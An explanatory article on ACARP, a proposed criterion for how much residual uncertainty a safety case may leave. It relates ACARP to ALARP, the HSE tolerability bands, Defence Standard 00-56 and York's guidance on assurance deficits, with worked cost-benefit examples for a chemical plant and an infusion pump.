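# As confident as reasonably practicable: a criterion for accepting residual uncertainty in safety cases

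## Safety cases, assurance deficits and the rule of reasonable practicability

"As confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP, is a proposed criterion for deciding how much doubt about a system's safety may remain when an organisation puts the system into use. It combines the safety case, in which the people responsible for a hazardous system argue that it is safe enough, with a British legal rule about how far they must reduce risk.

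### Safety cases and their evidence

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, for example, write safety cases for regulators to examine. The UK Government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) describes safety cases as the way these companies show that they understand their hazards and how to control them, but criticises the documents for having become excessively detailed. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, explains how it reaches decisions. It ranks the requirement for a safety case as stricter than a duty to notify the regulator of a hazard but less strict than a requirement for a licence.

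The main claim of a safety case might be that the risk of an explosion at a certain chemical plant is acceptably low. This claim is supported by narrower claims about the pressure vessel, the relief valves and the control software, which are supported in turn by test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is inductive. Unlike true premises in a deductive argument, the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it, so the plant could still explode even if every test report is accurate.

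We can sometimes calculate how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, considered a program that must fail no more than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). That chance drops to 1% when λt reaches about 4.6, so the owner needs some 46,000 hours without a failure, more than five years, to claim with 99% confidence that the program meets the requirement. After 10,000 failure-free hours, a little over a year, Thomas allows 50% confidence, although the same formula gives 63%.

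Even these figures depend on three conditions that Thomas names and a count of hours cannot establish: future inputs must resemble those in the record, someone must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and the software must not have changed during the recorded period. Suppose the program has controlled the pressure in a small chemical plant, and its owner now wants to use it in a larger one where pressure swings faster. The record contains no hours under those conditions. Operators kept the failure log by hand, and it may have gaps. The owner assumes that last spring's software update did not affect the pressure control, but has no analysis to support this.

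The untested conditions, the unsupported assumption and the untrustworthy log are all assurance deficits. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim made in a safety case, and an assurance deficit ("deficit" for short) is an uncertainty or lack of information that lowers that confidence. A deficit concerns what the owner knows, so there can be one even when the program is flawless, if the owner lacks good grounds for saying so. Thomas thinks that most arguments for reusing software in safety-critical systems fail on all three conditions.

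*Managing assurance deficits*, engineering guidance from the University of York, explains that some deficits will always remain because nobody can know a system and its environment completely. For some systems, testing for long enough to demonstrate the required reliability is also impractical. Guidance for aircraft makers sets a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for critical components, including software. Thomas calculates that 99% confidence in that figure would take 4.6 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 500,000 years. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to meet a far looser target of one failure in a thousand demands, which was feasible to demonstrate statistically.

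The York guidance gives the plant's owner four ways to deal with a deficit. The owner can change the design, perhaps by adding a relief valve that works without the software; restrict operation by running the plant at lower pressure; get the missing information by doing more tests under fast pressure swings; or accept the risk that comes with the deficit. The owner can also combine these, for example by starting the plant under tight restrictions and relaxing them as operating experience provides the missing information.

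A safety case therefore needs two arguments, which are best kept separate. The risk argument is that the plant's remaining risk is low enough, given its hazards and the valves and software that control them. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the risk argument, such as that the failure log is complete or that the tests covered the conditions of the new plant. A successful new test strengthens the confidence argument without making the plant any safer. Adding a relief valve does make the plant safer, but it also raises the question of how we know the valve will open.

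### The duty and the test in Edwards

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers owe a similar duty to other people whom their work may put at risk. Anyone with such a legal duty is called a duty holder. Engineers usually express the standard as a level of risk, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

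The Act does not define "reasonably practicable". The usual explanation comes from the Court of Appeal in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), where Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if they can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the Act by a quarter of a century. HSE still applies the test to duties under the Act.

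The test favours safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the starting presumption in HSE's guidance for new inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, is that the company will adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

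For the cases in between, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views in the files of the British pipeline operators' association, has a formula. With C for the cost of the measure and B for the money value of its benefits, a duty holder may refuse the measure only if

C / B > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor, the number of times by which cost must exceed benefit.

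### Three bands of risk

The weighing applies with different force to different risks. HSE sorts risks into three bands, a scheme it first published for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended to other industries. The figures below are its guidelines for one person's risk of death in a year.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable ("unacceptable" in HSE's diagram) | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity may not go on, whatever its benefits, unless changes bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
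| Tolerable if ALARP | From those limits down to 1 in 1,000,000 | The duty holder must reduce the risk until a further step would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more, though the duty to take reasonably practicable measures still holds |

Under a separate guideline for major industrial sites, an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. The July 2024 version of HSE's ALARP pages still refers readers to the 2001 document for details on tolerability.

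The numbers in the table are HSE policy, to be interpreted with common sense, rather than legal thresholds. HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate was about 1 in 21,400 for construction workers and 1 in 14,600 for workers in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit. HSE also cautioned, in a 1992 account of nuclear risk hosted by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that the limits do not transfer exactly from one industry to another.

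Some engineers would discard the bands. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that British law does not mention "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable" risks and does not require anyone to put a number on a risk. Miller adds that the Offshore Safety Case Regulations once required this but no longer do. The argument looks right on the wording of the law, and it is consistent with HSE's own description of the bands as policy. But the bands describe how the regulator thinks, so duty holders who must satisfy it have reason to know them.

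### How much is gross?

No court has given authoritative guidance on when a disproportion becomes gross. HSE declines to offer an algorithm in its guidance, updated in April 2023, but it does report rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B public inquiry in 1987: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its inspectors of major chemical hazards used similar numbers. The factor rises with the risk, so cost counts for less when the risk is high. HSE's guidance for those chemical sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, says the disproportion must be gross in every case but does not define "gross" either.

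An invented example shows the effect of the factor. A plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten neighbours. HSE's benchmark for preventing one death was about £1 million in 2001, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. The expected harm is 10 × 1/10,000 × £1 million, or £1,000 a year, which comes to £30,000 over a working life of thirty years, without discounting. A protective system that removed the danger entirely would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test only if it cost less than £30,000. But each neighbour bears a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public, so a factor of 10 seems apt, and the owner may refuse the system only if it costs more than £300,000. HSE does not consider whether the owner can afford it, so that all duty holders face the same standard.

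The gross disproportion test is now being challenged. In Baker v Quantum, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, a judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review for the government, took up the point in 2025 and recommended a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The UK Government replied in March 2026 that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with a consultation by the summer and final changes before the end of the year. On the wider reform, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported in September that there had been significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were over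 90 days late.

Most ALARP decisions don't involve a calculation of this kind. Inspectors usually compare what a duty holder does with relevant good practice, meaning the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law for that type of hazard. If good practice is to fit a guard on a machine, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs. HSE assumes that the people who set the standard already weighed cost against risk. A duty holder who prefers another method must show that it works at least as well.

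Good practice does not fully cover new technology or unusual combinations of hazards. In these cases, HSE expects the duty holder to follow it as far as it applies and then ask what more would help. The duty holder can often decide this by professional judgement, without figures, since a cheap measure that removes a large risk needs no analysis. Duty holders use formal cost-benefit analysis for harder cases, mostly in high-hazard industries, and HSE wants to see how much the result changes when the assumptions are varied. HSE does not accept this analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision, or as a reason to do less than established good practice requires.

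### What ALARP leaves open

The calculation for the ten neighbours assumed that the chance of an explosion was 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose that this estimate came from the handwritten failure log, and that the true figure could be 1 in 1,000. The most the owner might have to pay would then rise from £300,000 to £3 million. Each neighbour's risk would also be above the limit for the public, so the owner could no longer use cost as a reason not to reduce it. Yet the comparison of cost with benefit is done the same way whether the estimate came from a century of good records or from one engineer's guess.

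Where knowledge is limited, HSE tells its staff to assume credible bad scenarios, test how much their assumptions matter, and require stricter controls as uncertainty grows. This advice covers how to act while in doubt, but not how much a duty holder should spend on reducing the doubt. The test of gross disproportion is an awkward way to decide that, as HSE's own example shows. Frequent inspections of a critical component may reduce uncertainty about how likely it is to fail, but they don't make it less likely to fail unless someone acts on the findings. The cost of the inspections goes on one side of Asquith's scales, but it is less obvious what goes on the other, because the inspections have not yet reduced any risk.

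The only guidance HSE gives its staff on when to stop gathering information is that they must at some point judge that they have enough, and that they should avoid "paralysis by analysis". ALARP thus sets how far a duty holder must reduce a risk, but not how confident they must be in the estimate of that risk. Researchers at the University of York proposed ACARP in 2009 as a standard for that confidence.

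## Where the criterion came from and what it asks

The York researchers were working on a problem in British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence had changed its requirements for software suppliers, and neither side could easily tell when a supplier had provided enough evidence of safety.

### A standard that set goals

The requirements are in Defence Standard 00-56, which binds a contractor when the Ministry of Defence writes it into the contract. Issue 4, the Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), replaced an interim version from 2004. Earlier defence standards prescribed methods. Issue 4 requires a contractor to produce a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but allows much more freedom in how to do so.

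The Ministry gave some indication of how much evidence it wanted. The quantity and quality must be "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system", and with the system's complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Potential risk means the risk there would be without any safeguards. Evidence about a safeguard must be in proportion to how much the safeguard reduces risk. The contractor must also use diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument.

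None of this establishes when to stop gathering evidence. Engine control software for a helicopter clearly needs stronger evidence than software for the cabin lights, but the word "commensurate" does not help a contractor decide whether 10,000 hours of testing is enough or whether engineers must also analyse the code line by line. The Ministry accepts a system's risks when the contractor and the duty holder, who under this standard is a Ministry official, agree that there is sufficient evidence. If they cannot agree, they negotiate with the help of an independent arbitrator.

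In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, a 2010 summary of York's guidance, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues write that setting goals has the advantage of letting assessors judge software by what it does in a particular system. They also report that the lack of clear guidance on how to make that judgement was a problem for many projects. On the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, for example, the Ministry's project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe.

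The Ministry therefore asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, the research programme in which the York group worked, for guidance on meeting Issue 4. The result was the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software*, dated 24 August 2009, which has one strand for managers and one for engineers. It covers a project from bid assessment to the software's first acceptance, but not the years in service.

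The criterion's name changed slightly between 2009 and 2010. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid wrote "As Confident As Reasonably Practical" in a 2009 paper, and Hawkins and Kelly discussed sufficient software assurance in another paper that October. By the time all four wrote the 2010 overview, the last word had become "practicable", as in the Health and Safety at Work Act.

### Address each deficit or justify it

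The engineers' strand is about how to build a safety argument. At each step, engineers decide how to word a claim, how to support it, what to assume and what evidence to cite, and each decision can leave something out. The owner of the chemical plant might claim that the software keeps the pressure below a limit, assume that the pressure sensors are accurate, and cite tests in which the pressure changed slowly. The accuracy of the sensors and the software's response to fast changes are then possible deficits. Menon and colleagues want engineers to look for these gaps while writing the argument, so that they can use what they find to decide how to build it.

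The engineers must then address or justify each deficit. To address a deficit, they obtain the missing information, or enough of it to make the remaining deficit acceptable. To justify one, they show that its effect on the claimed risk position is already acceptable. The claimed risk position is the safety case's account of the hazards, the size of the risks and how the system controls them.

The justification is modelled on ALARP. Menon and colleagues sort deficits into the three bands that ALARP uses for risks. Nothing can justify an intolerable deficit, and a broadly acceptable one needs no further work. The contractor may leave a deficit in the middle band only if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the impact of leaving it. The contractor must give explicit reasons for every deficit that remains. These reasons apply to one system only, since an assumption that hardly matters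 in one safety case may be intolerable in another.

A safety case thus satisfies the criterion if it has no intolerable deficits and if, for every other deficit found, the engineers have addressed it, shown that its impact is negligible, or shown that addressing it would cost too much for what it would achieve. Menon and colleagues introduce the name only after describing the method, which they cautiously say "could be considered to help establish" a risk position that is ACARP.

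The main difference from ALARP is that the money is spent on getting information instead of reducing risk, and the information may be unwelcome. Tests with fast pressure swings could reveal that the software reacts too slowly, which would leave the owner with less confidence in the safety case. Menon and colleagues point out that any missing information could turn out to be evidence against the safety case. So despite its name, the criterion is better understood as a rule about how far to investigate than as an instruction to become confident.

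The rule also applies only to deficits that someone has found, so a contractor who searches less thoroughly has fewer deficits to justify. Menon and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring evidence that the contractor searched for counter-evidence, but they give no measure of how thorough the search must be.

### Two meanings of "deficit"

Menon and colleagues explain "assurance deficit" in two ways that do not quite agree. When they introduce safety cases, they write that there is a deficit if a safety case does not provide sufficient assurance, which makes a deficit a shortfall from some required level of confidence. When they describe the method, however, they count any residual uncertainty about the software's safety as a deficit and do not mention a required level.

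Thomas's figures for failure-free hours illustrate the difference. Suppose the plant's owner must show with 99% confidence that the program fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, which takes about 46,000 hours without a failure. The owner has 30,000 failure-free hours, enough for 95% confidence. If a deficit is a shortfall, the owner has a deficit of four percentage points and could try to justify it by showing that another 16,000 hours, nearly two years, would cost too much. With 46,000 hours, the owner would have no deficit to justify.

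If a deficit is any residual uncertainty, the 1% of doubt that remains after 46,000 hours is also a deficit, and the owner must consider whether more testing would be worth the cost. Nobody needs to choose 99% in advance. The owner has enough confidence once further evidence would cost too much, which might happen at 95% or at 99.9%.

If a deficit is a shortfall, a contractor can satisfy the criterion despite missing a target that someone else has set. If a deficit is any residual uncertainty, the criterion itself sets the target. The difference matters to the customer, who can see how far each supplier fell short of a fixed target. When the cost of evidence helps to set the target, two suppliers of similar programs can both satisfy the criterion with different levels of confidence because one program is harder to test. ALARP similarly lets more risk remain where safety measures are expensive,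 but HSE combines it with an upper limit on risk. ACARP needs the same kind of limit, which the band of intolerable deficits is meant to provide.

The broader meaning of "deficit" fits the rest of the method better. Menon and colleagues call deficits "almost inevitable", which would be odd if every deficit meant that a safety case provided too little assurance. They also ask managers to check that a safety argument provides adequate assurance and, separately, that it justifies all its deficits. Under the narrower meaning, an argument that passed the first check would have no deficits left to justify. York's current guidance on managing assurance deficits also fits the broader meaning better, since it treats some deficits as unavoidable.

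The narrower one still has some merit. Issue 4 already requires evidence commensurate with the risk, and some projects set safety integrity requirements, which specify how dependable a particular function must be. Menon and colleagues use these requirements to judge how important a claim is and how much confidence it needs. Engineers on such a project therefore have at least a rough target before they weigh any costs.

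### "Out of proportion" or "grossly disproportionate"

In Issue 4, the Ministry of Defence defines a risk as ALARP when the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and counts any loss of defence capability as part of the cost. Menon and colleagues state the cost test for deficits twice, each time writing that the cost must be "out of proportion", without "grossly".

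If "out of proportion" means only that the cost exceeds the benefit, a contractor can refuse to look for evidence much sooner than it can refuse a safety measure. Suppose a protective system and a programme of tests would each cost the plant's owner £100,000 and bring benefits worth £30,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the owner must install the protective system, because refusal becomes possible only at £300,000. But the owner may refuse the tests, because their cost exceeds their benefit. If the same factor applied to evidence, the owner would have to pay for both.

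One argument for the weaker test is that testing, like the inspections in HSE's example, does not reduce risk by itself, so it may be reasonable to favour measures that do. But a deficit can conceal a risk much larger than the estimate in the safety case, which is a reason to err on the side of safety here too. Menon and colleagues argue for neither test and describe their approach as similar to ALARP, so their wording may be shorthand rather than a deliberate choice. They also say that developers should expect to spend more on deficits with a greater impact, but that would be true under both tests.

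Under either reading, the York guidance could not relax the law. The Ministry warns in the preface to Issue 4 that complying with the standard does not relieve anyone of their legal obligations. If a court regarded a set of tests as one of the measures an employer must take so far as is reasonably practicable, the legal duty would apply whatever the guidance allowed. As under ALARP, a contractor who wants to leave a deficit open must show why that is acceptable.

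### What became of the name and the idea

Menon and colleagues expected to update the York guidance throughout the life of Issue 4. They planned to add material on the strengths and limits of different types of evidence and on the use of civil standards such as DO-178B, which covers aircraft software. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) was still written for defence projects and set out what software suppliers should provide, but by then the Ministry was moving towards a separate standard for software.

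The Ministry had previously had a software standard, 00-55. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, recounts that the Ministry declared it obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to provide guidance on software instead. Jolliffe writes that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts, of which the York document was presumably one. Meanwhile, 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, and the Ministry decided to reissue it. The Military Aviation Authority (2015) considered that the new version, together with Issue 5 of 00-56, gave a clear requirement for safety-related software, and proposed to remove a reference to Issue 4 from its own design standard for aircraft. A later edition of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), covers both software and programmable hardware.

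Part of the idea remains in Issue 8 of 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). If the evidence falls short, the contractor must give the rationale for operating the system and explain how to mitigate the remaining risk. A contractor who cannot provide a rationale should raise the problem with the Ministry, so that the people accountable for safety can help address the shortfall. These clauses resemble York's choice between addressing a deficit and justifying it, but they do not mention ACARP or compare the cost of more evidence with its benefit. They also require a different kind of justification. A rationale for operating a system could be that the armed forces urgently need it, whereas under ACARP the contractor must explain why it did not obtain the missing evidence.

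Engineers who write general guidance on safety cases are still concerned with proportion. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, is meant to help people write cases that are "proportionate to the confidence required". An assurance case is like a safety case, but may concern another property, such as security. The group expects each case to state what level of confidence is acceptable and why, and to report any deficiencies in the evidence. In the broader version of ACARP, people weigh costs to decide how much confidence to require. Under the group's guidance, they start with the required confidence and match their effort to it. In 2021 the group was still preparing a separate paper on proportionality.

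York's current guidance on managing deficits keeps the concept of a deficit and still allows one to be accepted along with its risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) applies proportion to an earlier stage of the work. Hawkins is concerned about confirmation bias, developers' tendency to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Hawkins proposes that developers pause each time they add a level to the risk argument and look for challenges, meaning reasons the argument might be wrong. For an insulin pump, for example, the list of hazards may be incomplete, and reports from earlier pumps may show that some patients are allergic to the materials.

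Developers could list such challenges indefinitely, so Hawkins advises them to be "reasonable and proportionate" and to concentrate on those that could seriously threaten the safety case. The 2010 overview left open how hard to look for doubts, and Hawkins's answer depends on the importance of the challenge, not the cost of the search. Developers can respond to a challenge in five ways: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor the system in use. The list does not include leaving a valid challenge unanswered because an answer would cost too much.

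## Rating a deficit and weighing the cost of closing it

Menon and colleagues describe a method in which engineers rate a deficit before considering the cost of more evidence. They rate how much the deficit could undermine the claimed risk position, based on how much the affected claim matters and how much the deficit weakens it.

In an invented example, a company makes an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The pump's software includes a cut-off that stops the flow if the dose exceeds a limit. The pump has ten operating modes, such as steady flow and single doses on request, and the company has tested the cut-off in eight of them. The lack of test results for the other two is a deficit.

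### How much the claim matters

Menon and colleagues want engineers to work out which part of the claimed risk position a deficit could undermine. The missing tests cast doubt on the company's estimate of how often the pump will deliver an overdose, but they do not affect the list of hazards, because the company already knows that an overdose can kill.

Some claims support more of the safety case than others. Menon and colleagues give the example of a voter, a component that compares the results of several computers doing the same calculation and passes on the majority result. If one of three computers fails, the voter passes on the result from the other two and no harm follows, but if the voter fails, it can pass on a wrong result even when all three computers are right. Because much of the system's risk reduction depends on the voter, claims about it need more confidence than claims about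 any one computer.

The pump's cut-off matters less if a mechanical valve also limits the flow than if nothing else would stop an overdose. An engineer therefore has to know the whole pump to rate the claim about the cut-off, but a firm that supplies only the software may not know whether there is a valve. Menon and colleagues recognise that information is often communicated poorly across such contractual boundaries, and they advise the customer to tell the supplier more about the wider system where necessary.

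### How much the deficit weakens the claim

The second step is to judge how much the missing information would increase confidence in the claim. In 2009, the York researchers named three factors that affect this: scope, independence and reinforcement.

Scope is how much of the claim the evidence covers. The pump's tests cover eight of its ten modes, but that fraction alone is a poor measure of scope. The eight successful tests are also good evidence about the other two modes if all ten call the same few lines of cut-off code, but much weaker evidence if those two calculate the dose differently, for example from the patient's weight.

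Independence concerns whether the items of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the company also has a code review that covers all ten modes. If the reviewer and the testers both worked from a specification with the wrong dose limit, both would approve a faulty cut-off.

Reinforcement is how far separate items support the same part of the claim, so that one can make up for a weakness in another. The review and the tests reinforce each other in the eight tested modes, but only the review supports the claim in the other two.

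In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly later proposed a method that helps engineers find such weaknesses in the evidence. It consists of three questions about each item. The first is whether evidence of this type can support the claim at all. Testing can reveal faults but, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972, can never show that there are none. The second is whether this particular item can support the claim. A code review is of little use if the reviewer read an old version of the code. The third is whether the item is trustworthy.

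To answer the last question, Hawkins and Kelly use a short list of prompts to imagine what could have gone wrong when people produced the evidence. "Less" might suggest that the testers lacked the necessary skill, and "as well as" that the developers also did the testing, so nobody independent checked their work. "Other than" might suggest that someone wrote down the wrong expected result, in which case a faulty cut-off would pass the test.

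Besides more tests, Hawkins and Kelly suggest adding a different type of evidence, changing the claim, or arguing that the existing evidence is good enough. The pump's maker could analyse the code mathematically for every mode. It could claim only that the cut-off works in eight modes, and disable the other two. Or it could show that all ten modes run the same cut-off code. This might take an engineer a day, so the company should look into it before asking what further tests would cost.

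### Sorting deficits into bands

The two judgements together give the deficit's overall impact, which determines whether it is intolerable, broadly acceptable or in the band between. If it is in the middle band, the company may weigh the cost of closing it.

Menon and colleagues give no rule for combining the two judgements, so the engineer must decide whether a slight weakness in a vital claim, or a serious weakness in a minor one, belongs in the middle band. They also give no boundaries between the bands, whereas HSE publishes yearly risks of death for the ALARP bands. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the company may consider cost.

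The same deficit can fall into different bands in different systems, because a flaw can have very different consequences. Suppose two pumps use identical software, and their makers have tested the cut-off in the same eight modes. One pump delivers a mild drug to adults and has a mechanical valve that keeps the flow below a harmful rate, so the missing tests may be broadly acceptable. The other delivers a strong opioid to newborn babies and has no other protection against an overdose, so the missing tests may be intolerable.

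For this reason, Menon and colleagues want engineers to adapt even the York templates for safety arguments to each system. A company can also move a deficit into a lower band without learning anything new about the software. If the maker of the second pump adds a valve, the claim about the cut-off matters less, and the missing tests may become tolerable.

If a project has an unjustified deficit and no plan that would deal with it, its managers can add new tasks to the plan, compensate with protective measures elsewhere in the system, or repeat part of the development. If none of these would work, they end the process and consider changing where and how the software will be used.

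### The price of information

Menon and colleagues write of "buying" information about the system when a deficit falls in the middle band. They give no formula for deciding when the information costs too much, but we can adapt UKOPA's formula for safety measures. This requires putting a money value on the benefit of the evidence.

Evidence prevents a loss only if there is a flaw, the evidence reveals it, and someone then repairs it. Let p be the chance that there is a flaw, d the chance that the evidence reveals a flaw that is there, and L the expected loss if the flaw stays. If the company does not seek the evidence, its expected loss is p × L. If it does, and repairs any flaw that it finds, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, because the evidence may still miss the flaw. The benefit is the difference between these amounts, p × d × L. With C for the cost of the evidence, the company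 may refuse to obtain it only if

C / (p × d × L) > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor, as for safety measures.

The formula assumes that repairs cost almost nothing. If a repair costs R, the benefit falls to p × d × (L − R). The formula also leaves out false alarms, which could lead the company to repair sound software. Above all, it assumes that the company would act on what it learned. If the company would sell the pump unchanged whatever the results, the tests would have no benefit, however likely a flaw was.

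HSE tells its staff to reduce a measure's cost by the value of any benefits it brings outside health and safety. If tests costing £60,000 also saved the pump's maker £15,000 in warranty repairs, C would be £45,000.

### The pump in figures

Suppose there are no such savings, so testing the cut-off in the two remaining modes costs £60,000. Suppose also that the tests would reveal 90% of flaws, the expected loss from a flaw is £800,000, and repairs cost almost nothing. These figures, like the pump, are invented. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) adjusts HSE's 2001 benchmark for preventing one death to about £2.5 million in 2025 prices. At that value, a loss of £800,000 is equivalent to a 32% chance that a flaw would kill one patient while the pumps are in service.

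If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the expected benefit of the tests is 0.05 × 0.9 × £800,000, or £36,000. The cost is about 1.7 times the benefit, which is below a disproportion factor of 3, so the company must run the tests. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the benefit is only £7,200 and the cost is about 8.3 times the benefit, so the company may refuse.

| Chance of a flaw (p) | Expected benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
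|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £72,000 | 0.8 | Must test | Must test | Must test |
| 5% | £36,000 | 1.7 | May refuse | Must test | Must test |
| 1% | £7,200 | 8.3 | May refuse | May refuse | Must test |
| 0.5% | £3,600 | 16.7 | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

With a factor of 3, the answer changes when p is about 2.8%. With a factor of 1, which is one way to read the York phrase "out of proportion", it changes at 8.3%. With a factor of 10, which UKOPA recommends to pipeline operators that have not set their own, it changes at 0.8%.

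The switching point also depends on the other inputs. With the original benchmark of £1 million for preventing a death, the loss would be £320,000, and the company could refuse the tests at any p below 6.9%. Discounting has a smaller effect. HSE discounts future health and safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, so spreading the £800,000 loss evenly over ten years would raise the switching point only from 2.8% to about 3%.

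The company can look up a discount rate and a value for preventing a death, but not p, the chance of a flaw in the two untested modes. The deficit leaves p unknown, and the company would have little need for the tests if it knew p with any precision.

A ratio below the factor also does not prove that testing is the best response. Suppose the company could remove the danger entirely by disabling the two modes, at a cost of £20,000 in lost sales. At a p of 5%, selling the pump untested carries an expected loss of £40,000. Disabling the modes would cost less than either that loss or the £60,000 needed for tests. Under the rule, the company may not leave the deficit and do nothing, but it may choose a safer design instead of tests. Menon and colleagues allow for this by counting the cost of extra protective measures as part of a deficit's possible impact.

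### Whether judgement is enough

Menon and colleagues say a formal cost-benefit analysis is possible in theory, but that in many cases "a qualitative consideration of these issues will be more beneficial". They advise engineers who cannot form a judgement to ask an expert. HSE takes a similar view of most ALARP decisions.

This method can work without a value for p, because the company needs to know only whether p is above or below the switching point. If the tests cost £2,000 instead of £60,000, the switching point with a factor of 3 would be about 0.09%. Few engineers would claim to be that sure of untested software, so the company should run the tests, and no one needs to calculate anything. If the tests cost £2 million, the company could refuse them unless p was above 93%, and if it thought a flaw was that likely, it should repair the software instead.

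The judgement is much harder at £60,000. Two experienced engineers might reasonably put p at 5% and 1%. Describing the chance as "low" doesn't help, because both would use that word. The qualitative approach therefore settles the easy cases but doesn't resolve disagreements about the hard ones, where engineers most need a rule.

The company can use its existing test results to estimate the chance of a flaw in the untested modes, but the estimate depends on what an engineer believed before the tests. The cut-off worked in all eight modes that the company tested. Suppose an engineer treats the modes as similar to one another and starts with no idea how common flaws are, so that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The chance of a flaw in at least one of the two remaining modes is then 2 in 11, or 18%, and the company must test them. A second engineer starts from experience that about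 one mode in 100 has such a flaw, and gives this the weight of 100 earlier modes. With the same eight successes, the chance is then 1.8%, and the company may refuse to test.

If similar projects have found evidence of faults connected with the same kind of deficit, Menon and colleagues suggest using the effect on those projects to predict the effect on this one. This would help estimate p if, say, the company had made twenty earlier pumps and kept good records of their faults, but it helps much less when the software is new.

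*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examines a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks, reports significant doubt among practitioners that a probability expressing confidence in a whole safety case could be reliable in absolute terms. The paper nevertheless uses a quantitative method, Assurance 2.0, because it was expected to be useful for comparisons. Comparisons would help the pump's maker choose which of two deficits to investigate first, but not decide whether to stop, because the switching point of 2.8% is an absolute number.

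A company could instead calculate the ratio for a range of values, as HSE expects, particularly from duty holders who want to refuse a measure. For the pump, values from 1% to 5% give ratios from 8.3 down to 1.7, which fall on both sides of the factor of 3, so the company has not shown that the cost is disproportionate. Since Menon and colleagues require an explicit justification for every deficit that remains, the company has to run the tests or find another remedy.

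Putting the burden of proof on the company settles the case without anyone knowing p. It also removes the incentive to stay ignorant, since a wide range of plausible values makes it harder for the company to refuse tests. But it can be expensive. For new software, an honest range for p might be 0.1% to 20%. With a factor of 3, the top of that range would justify spending up to £432,000 on tests. A company that must always assume the top of the range could rarely refuse anything, so the comparison with cost would have little effect.

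UKOPA reports similar guidance from the Irish utilities regulator. If nobody can assess the benefit of a safety measure with enough certainty, the operator should apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty alone does not justify omitting preventive action. This principle is easier to apply to a valve than to a test, because a valve prevents overdoses whether or not the software has a flaw, while a test prevents them only if it finds one. For the pump, precaution is a stronger reason to fit the valve or disable the two modes than to spend £60,000 testing whether the modes are safe.

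### A worked case from weld inspection

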